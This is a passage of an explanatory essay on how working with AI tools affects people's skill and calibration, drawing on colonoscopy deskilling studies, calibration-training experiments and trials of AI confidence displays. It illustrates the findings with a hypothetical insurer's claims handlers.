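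People who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Starting alone did not reduce use below the control group's level, so the difference came from the early use of AI. Participants generally agreed that the tasks were quicker to do alone, but those who had started with AI agreed less, by about 0.34 points on a seven-point scale.

The study shows at most one turn of the loop. The researchers asked about speed only after people had chosen whether to use AI, so the answers can't show that a belief about speed caused the choice. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, people could also have repeated what they did in the first two tasks out of habit. The study also compared the beliefs of people who had worked with AI and people who had worked alone. The second group had just discovered how quick such tasks are, so part of the gap may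 come from their beliefs becoming more accurate.

The study ended after four tasks, so it suggests but doesn't establish that using AI leads people to rely on it more and more. Use might climb from week to week, or it might settle at a slightly higher level after the first few tries.

### Detection rates after AI arrived

Overconfidence can also grow when a person's skill declines but her confidence stays the same. The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors get little feedback on the adenomas they miss, because nothing reveals the miss at the time and any cancer may take years to appear.

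*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

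Before they had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. After it was introduced, the figure on days without AI was 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a fall of 6 points with a margin of 1.6 to 10.5. On days with AI the rate was 25.3%, higher than on days without it but no better than before AI was introduced.

If 40% of patients had an adenoma, the doctors would have found an adenoma in 71% of them before AI and 56% afterwards. A doctor who still thought she was finding 71% would be overconfident in her own performance by 15 percentage points.

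Doctors could hardly have noticed the fall in their detection rates from their own records. On average, each did about 42 unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 34 after, so the difference between a doctor's two rates has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure confidence, so nobody knows whether it stayed the same. Doctors who felt out of practice might have become less sure of themselves as their detection rates fell.

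### Was AI the cause?

The Polish study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so other changes at the time could explain the decline. The most obvious is the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. This freed capacity for patients from the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths.

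Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. It was largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall on their own. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, which matter more for cancer, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

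van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when an AI reliably looks for growths. That need not harm patients as long as doctors can still manage when the AI fails or misleads them. In a reply published with the letter, the Polish researchers described their own work as a source of hypotheses and not a definitive result.

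Later studies did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the patients with a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
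| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed clearly from its rate before. But for the experienced doctors, a fall of about 5 points is still within the margin of error, and the results would not have shown a decline limited to smaller growths. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone.

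That explanation fits a Japanese study less well, because its colonoscopies with and without AI took place over the same three years. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the colonoscopies done without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who had started with low rates showed no clear change. But three years of ordinary practice could have offset any loss of skill caused by AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair. Doctors may become less accurate after working with AI, but these studies do not establish that they do.

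### How to supply the missing comparison

An insurer could measure how its AI affects claims handlers' work by having them do a random share of their files without it. This would show how well they decide unaided, just as accepting some applicants at random shows how those who would otherwise be rejected would have done. Handlers should register each file before a coin toss decides whether they can use the AI on it, and the insurer should count every registered file. Otherwise, handlers could save the hard files for when they have the AI, as METR's programmers did.

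The insurer also needs to time each file from opening to closing, including the time she spends on prompts and on checking the AI's answers. Asking her afterwards how long a file took can't replace this measurement. METR (2026) treats such estimates as useful but flawed in its May 2026 survey of AI use, because people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. Timing is harder when someone works on another task while an AI agent runs, which is one reason METR distrusts some of its own recent data.

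Measuring only the time taken can mislead if the work also changes. Some of METR's programmers said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The insurer could therefore remove any obvious traces of the AI from the finished files and have a second handler judge them without knowing which ones involved it.

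Speed is much easier to measure than accuracy. Suppose files take ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five, and a handler closes 40 a day. After ten days, with 200 files handled using the AI and 200 without it, she would know its effect on her time per file to within about a minute. If about 70% of her decisions are right, she would know its effect on accuracy only to within 9 points, even if the reviewer never made a mistake. Narrowing that to 3 points would take 90 working days, though an insurer could do it sooner by pooling several handlers' files.

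People who dislike working without AI may refuse to join a trial or drop out of it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials in which participants can't choose their tasks. It could also assign each person, instead of each task, to the AI or no-AI condition. This would stop participants from withholding particular tasks, but people who depend on AI would be even less likely to sign up, and METR would need more participants to detect the same effect.

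Even with a perfect coin toss, the insurer is comparing the handler's work with AI to her unaided work as it is now. If a year with the AI has made her worse at unaided work, the AI will look more helpful than it is, as may have happened at the Polish centres. To detect this, an insurer has to measure its handlers before it introduces the system, and compare them over the same months with handlers who don't yet have it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off.

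## Practice with feedback: when repetition corrects overconfidence

Weather forecasters get the feedback that a claims handler lacks. They estimate the chance of rain tomorrow, and a day later they know whether it rained. The weather doesn't depend on the forecast, so they also see what happens on the days they expected to be dry, whereas a hiring panel never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done.

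The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites evidence that US National Weather Service forecasters show little or no overconfidence. The same is true of expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who also get regular feedback. A summary of a 1981 research review, reposted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), describes weather forecasters as quite well calibrated and adds that they typically have several years' experience giving probabilities.

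Like the loan officer, forecasters still have to add up their results, because a single dry day doesn't prove a 70% chance of rain wrong. A forecaster who gives that chance on 30 days expects nine of them to be dry.

Feedback may not be the reason forecasters are well calibrated. They also state probabilities every working day, which few other people do, and some of their forecasts may be easy. Training experiments are better evidence of what feedback can do.

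### Two hundred answers, then a report

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people detailed feedback after each of 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements. Participants improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with only three sessions. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

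People in the longer course improved because they saw how their confidence compared with their accuracy over many answers, even though they never learned the correct answer to any individual question. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest why this might be enough. People's accuracy rises with their confidence, so they have some sense of when they are right, and their mistake may lie mainly in turning that sense into a number. A handler who says "90%" when she feels fairly sure, but is right 75% of those times, only has to learn to say "75%".

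In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested some of these people again three months to a year later. They gave 500 general-knowledge questions to 15 people who had taken the training, 12 who had not, and the eight confidence-judgement experts described earlier.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Answers given as certain | Certain answers that were right |
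|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74% | 68% | 6 points | 22% | 85% |
| Trained | 65% | 67% | −3 points | 10% | 96% |
| Experts | 68% | 75% | −7 points | 8% | 97% |

The trained group was the best calibrated, which suggests that the training lasted. But a third of the original trainees did not return, and those who did were told to be as well calibrated as possible, while the untrained group was not. The experts had overcorrected.

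Training also did not teach people to adjust their confidence to a question's difficulty. The trained group was more confident on the easier half of the questions than on the harder half, but the difference was only 30% of what it should have been, compared with 37% for the untrained group and 60% for the experts. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff point out that the trained group may simply have been lucky, because the test was about as hard as the questions they had trained on.

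Suppose a claims handler has trained on files where she is right 67% of the time, and her confidence is now also 67%. She then moves to harder files and is right on only half. Her accuracy has fallen by 17 points, but if her confidence falls by only 30% of that, it drops to 62%, and she is 12 points overconfident despite her training.

Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that training people to be calibrated may be misplaced. Calibration alone is a limited goal. A handler who is right on 70% of claims can be calibrated by saying "70%" every time, even if she has no idea which claims she got wrong.

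### Outcomes, totals and calibration scores

Suppose a handler decides 200 claims in a week. She is 95% sure of her decision on 100 of them and gets 80 right. She is 65% sure on the other 100 and gets 60 right. If she sees only individual outcomes, she learns of her 60 errors one at a time. A running total shows that she is right 70% of the time, which she can compare with her average confidence of 80%. A full calibration report shows that she is overconfident by 15 points in the first group and 5 points in the second, so she knows how much to lower her confidence in each.

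Such a report needs many cases. With ten claims at 95% confidence, chance could easily hide or exaggerate a 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy. Estimating one person's calibration often takes 100 answers or more, which may be why the 1980 training used 200 per session.

A scoring rule gives feedback by scoring each answer, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. The Brier score, a common rule, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. An answer given at 95% confidence scores 0.0025 if it is right and about 0.90 if it is wrong. At 65%, the scores are about 0.12 and 0.42.

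Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested two kinds of feedback in two experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose the more populous of two urban areas and stated their confidence. One group learned after each answer whether it was right, and after each block of questions its percentage correct. A second group also received a score for each answer, based on a different scoring rule, and learned after each block whether they were over- or underconfident overall. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration compared with a control group.

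This is hard to reconcile with the improvement in 1980, since many of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's questions also concerned city populations. The earlier feedback was more detailed, and Martin and Mandel note that successful training usually involves intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. The earlier experiments also included only 24 people in total.

Shorter training can help a little. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2024) had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of their training took less than 30 minutes and modestly reduced overconfidence. They call the study exploratory, and the result depends on a statistical method that matches similar students.

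None of this training involved an AI. In studies of AI-assisted decisions, Jones and colleagues tested feedback on individual outcomes, and Lu and Yin tested feedback that gave a single figure for the AI's accuracy. Both kinds of feedback changed how much people relied on the AI, though many participants in a study by Biswas and colleagues kept reporting the same belief about the AI after each outcome. None of these experiments gave people a calibration report on the decisions they made with the AI, which a handler would need to find out whether she is too sure of those decisions.

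### Learning caution from an underconfident AI

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested whether people can become better calibrated just by watching an AI express uncertainty. Its 300 American participants judged the probability that a white blood cell in a photograph was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. After studying 40 examples, they judged 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each one instead of the answer. Finally, they judged 180 cells without the AI or any feedback, and a better Brier score gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus.

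The AI was right about 94% of the time, and participants knew this. Three groups saw different information about its confidence. One saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system because the researchers had trained it to reproduce human probability judgements. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match the AI's accuracy, most of them close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the AI's answer.

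The paper describes each group's calibration with a curve,

log(q/(1 − q)) = α log(p/(1 − p)) + β

where p is the probability people state and q is the share of such cells that really are blasts. Perfect calibration means α = 1 and β = 0, and an α below 1 means that people's probabilities are too extreme. The table uses the fitted values of α to calculate how often people were right when they were 90% sure. It leaves out β, which was small.

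| What people saw from the AI | Right when 90% sure, before and after | Overall accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 65%, 77% | 70%, 74% |
| Probabilities matched to its accuracy | 65%, 65% | 69%, 72% |
| Answer only | 65%, 67% | 67%, 70% |

Only the group that saw the cautious AI became clearly better calibrated. At the 90% level, its overconfidence fell from about 25 points to 13. In the other two groups, almost half of answers were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher, both before and after they saw the AI. A hundred correct answers had not made them more cautious, which fits Martin and Mandel's result.

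People seem to have learned to be less sure in general, but not which cells they should doubt more. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups, and an exploratory analysis found no sign that the cautious group had become better at separating hard cells from easy ones. In the income experiment, people's confidence also moved towards the AI's. In the cell experiment, that shift helped because the AI's caution suited people who were right only about 70% of the time. Someone already underconfident might have become worse calibrated.

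The cautious display did not reduce anyone's accuracy in the final test, but it could harm decisions made while the AI is present. If an AI reports 75% confidence when it is 94% likely to be right, a handler who is 80% sure of the opposite answer has good reason to overrule it, and will usually be wrong. The experiment did not measure this harm because participants made no second judgement after seeing the AI's prediction. The paper cites earlier evidence that people can make more accurate decisions when an AI appears more certain, and recommends disclosing any adjustment to the confidence it displays.

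The final test also took place in the same session, so it does not show whether the improvement would last a week or carry over to another task. Calibration may still be worth teaching, because it seems to affect how well people use an AI. According to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Ma and colleagues found in 2024 that better-calibrated people rely on AI more selectively and make better joint decisions. Caplin and colleagues found in 2025 that better-calibrated people gain more from an AI's help, especially if they are not very good at the task.

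### Have experiments given people enough chance to learn?

The 74 studies described at the start came from a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that human-AI teams do worse on average than their better member would alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that this result is too pessimistic, because so few of the studies gave people a chance to learn. To test this, they compared the studies with and without feedback. The table shows the team's performance minus that of its better member, in standard deviations, with the range of uncertainty.

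| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its advice | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The clearest result is that teams did badly when they had explanations but no feedback. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations are useful only if people can learn from outcomes when to believe them. For example, if an AI often recommends an investigation because a customer has made three claims in a year, a handler who sees the outcomes may learn that this reason seldom points to fraud, while a handler who doesn't see them knows only that the reason sounds sensible.

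The comparison with feedback is much less certain. Both averages for studies with feedback could be zero or negative, and in studies without explanations there was no evidence that feedback helped. The studies also differed in their tasks, and perhaps researchers gave feedback mainly on tasks where people and AI systems combine well. Only five of the papers with feedback included explanations, and more than half of their results came from one paper. The title of the group's 2026 paper is more cautious, calling human learning "understudied but promising" instead of "crucial".

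One experiment shows how well people can do with plenty of practice. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people to identify objects in 256 distorted photographs. Participants completed four rounds, each with 48 photographs they classified with an AI's help and then 16 they classified alone. They saw the correct answer after every photograph.

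People became more accurate with the AI's help even when the AI was less accurate than they were. Their accuracy came close to a demanding upper limit, which counts a photograph as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right. The trials without the AI may have helped by showing people how accurate they were alone, a comparison that the programmers in METR's study lacked.

But everyone in the experiment received feedback, so the feedback may not have been the cause. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also point out that people are experts at recognising everyday objects. Someone who can see that a photograph shows a bicycle doesn't need feedback to reject an AI's answer that it shows a chair, but claims handlers can't check a recommendation that easily.

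### When people learn that the AI is too sure of itself

Even accurate information about an AI can lead people to distrust it too much. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants judged ten practice photographs and then 30 more, answering each one before and after seeing the AI's advice.

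In the first experiment, 126 people received no feedback. In the second, another 126 had extra support during practice. The researchers told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, showed them after each photograph whether their final answer was right, and told them their own accuracy and the AI's at the end. Nobody received feedback on the last 30 photographs.

| AI's stated confidence | Support in practice | Noticed the mismatch | AI's advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
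|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (too high) | No | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 74% | 46% | 8.0 points |
| 60% (too low) | No | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 76% | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | No | – | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 70% (correct) | Yes | – | 59% | 12.5 points |

Support helped people notice that the AI was overconfident. They followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. They did no worse than people without support, but they gained less than people whose AI was well calibrated. They had stopped trusting the AI's answers as well as its confidence figures, although this AI was as accurate as the AI in the other groups.

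If an AI reports 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time, people should ideally subtract 10 points from its stated confidence and keep using it. People were right about 65% of the time on their own, so the AI was slightly more accurate. Its advice helped in every group. If people began at 65%, a gain of 8 points took them to 73%, above the AI's 70%.

The wording of the warning may have caused some of the distrust. Participants read that the AI was often very certain of less dependable answers, with the example of an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. The 20-point gap in that example is twice the real gap. Participants received the warning together with outcomes and accuracy figures, so the experiment cannot show which of these made them reject more advice, or whether outcomes alone would have had a different effect.

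An insurer that finds its AI overconfident could show handlers a corrected confidence figure for each recommendation, so that they do not have to make the adjustment themselves. If recommendations marked "80%" turn out to be right 70% of the time, the screen can show 70%. Li and colleagues also regard better-calibrated AI as the fundamental solution. But the corrected figure would not correct a handler's overconfidence in her own judgement, and the insurer needs claims with known outcomes to calculate it.

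### Choosing which cases to check

An insurer can rarely afford to investigate every claim, so handlers get feedback on only a sample. Suppose 80% of its claims are routine, and the AI is right on 95% of those. The other 20% are unusual, and the AI is right on half of those. The AI's overall accuracy is then 86%.

If the insurer checks only routine claims because they are cheaper to investigate, the AI will appear to be right 95% of the time. Handlers who believe that figure will overestimate the AI's accuracy by 9 percentage points overall and by 45 points on unusual claims. Checking more routine claims will make them more confident in the figure without correcting it. If the insurer checks equal numbers of routine and unusual claims and takes a simple average, the AI will appear to be right 72.5% of the time, which is 13.5 points below its actual overall accuracy.

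A random sample avoids both errors. With 200 claims, the margin of error for the AI's overall accuracy is about 5 percentage points. But only about 40 claims will be unusual, so the margin for them is about 15 points. The insurer can learn more about unusual claims by checking 100 unusual and 100 routine ones. It would then need to give the routine results four times as much weight when calculating overall accuracy.

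Handlers should see the accuracy for unusual claims separately. The overall accuracy of 86% is correct, but a handler who applies it to an unusual claim, where accuracy is 50%, is overconfident by 36 points.

The choice of practice files raises the same problem. Old investigated claims are convenient because their outcomes are known, but most were investigated because a handler found them suspicious. A handler who trains on them learns how confident to be about suspicious claims, and that confidence may be too high or too low for the ordinary claims that make up most of her work. The insurer would do better to investigate a random batch of recent claims and use those for practice, even if the results take several months.
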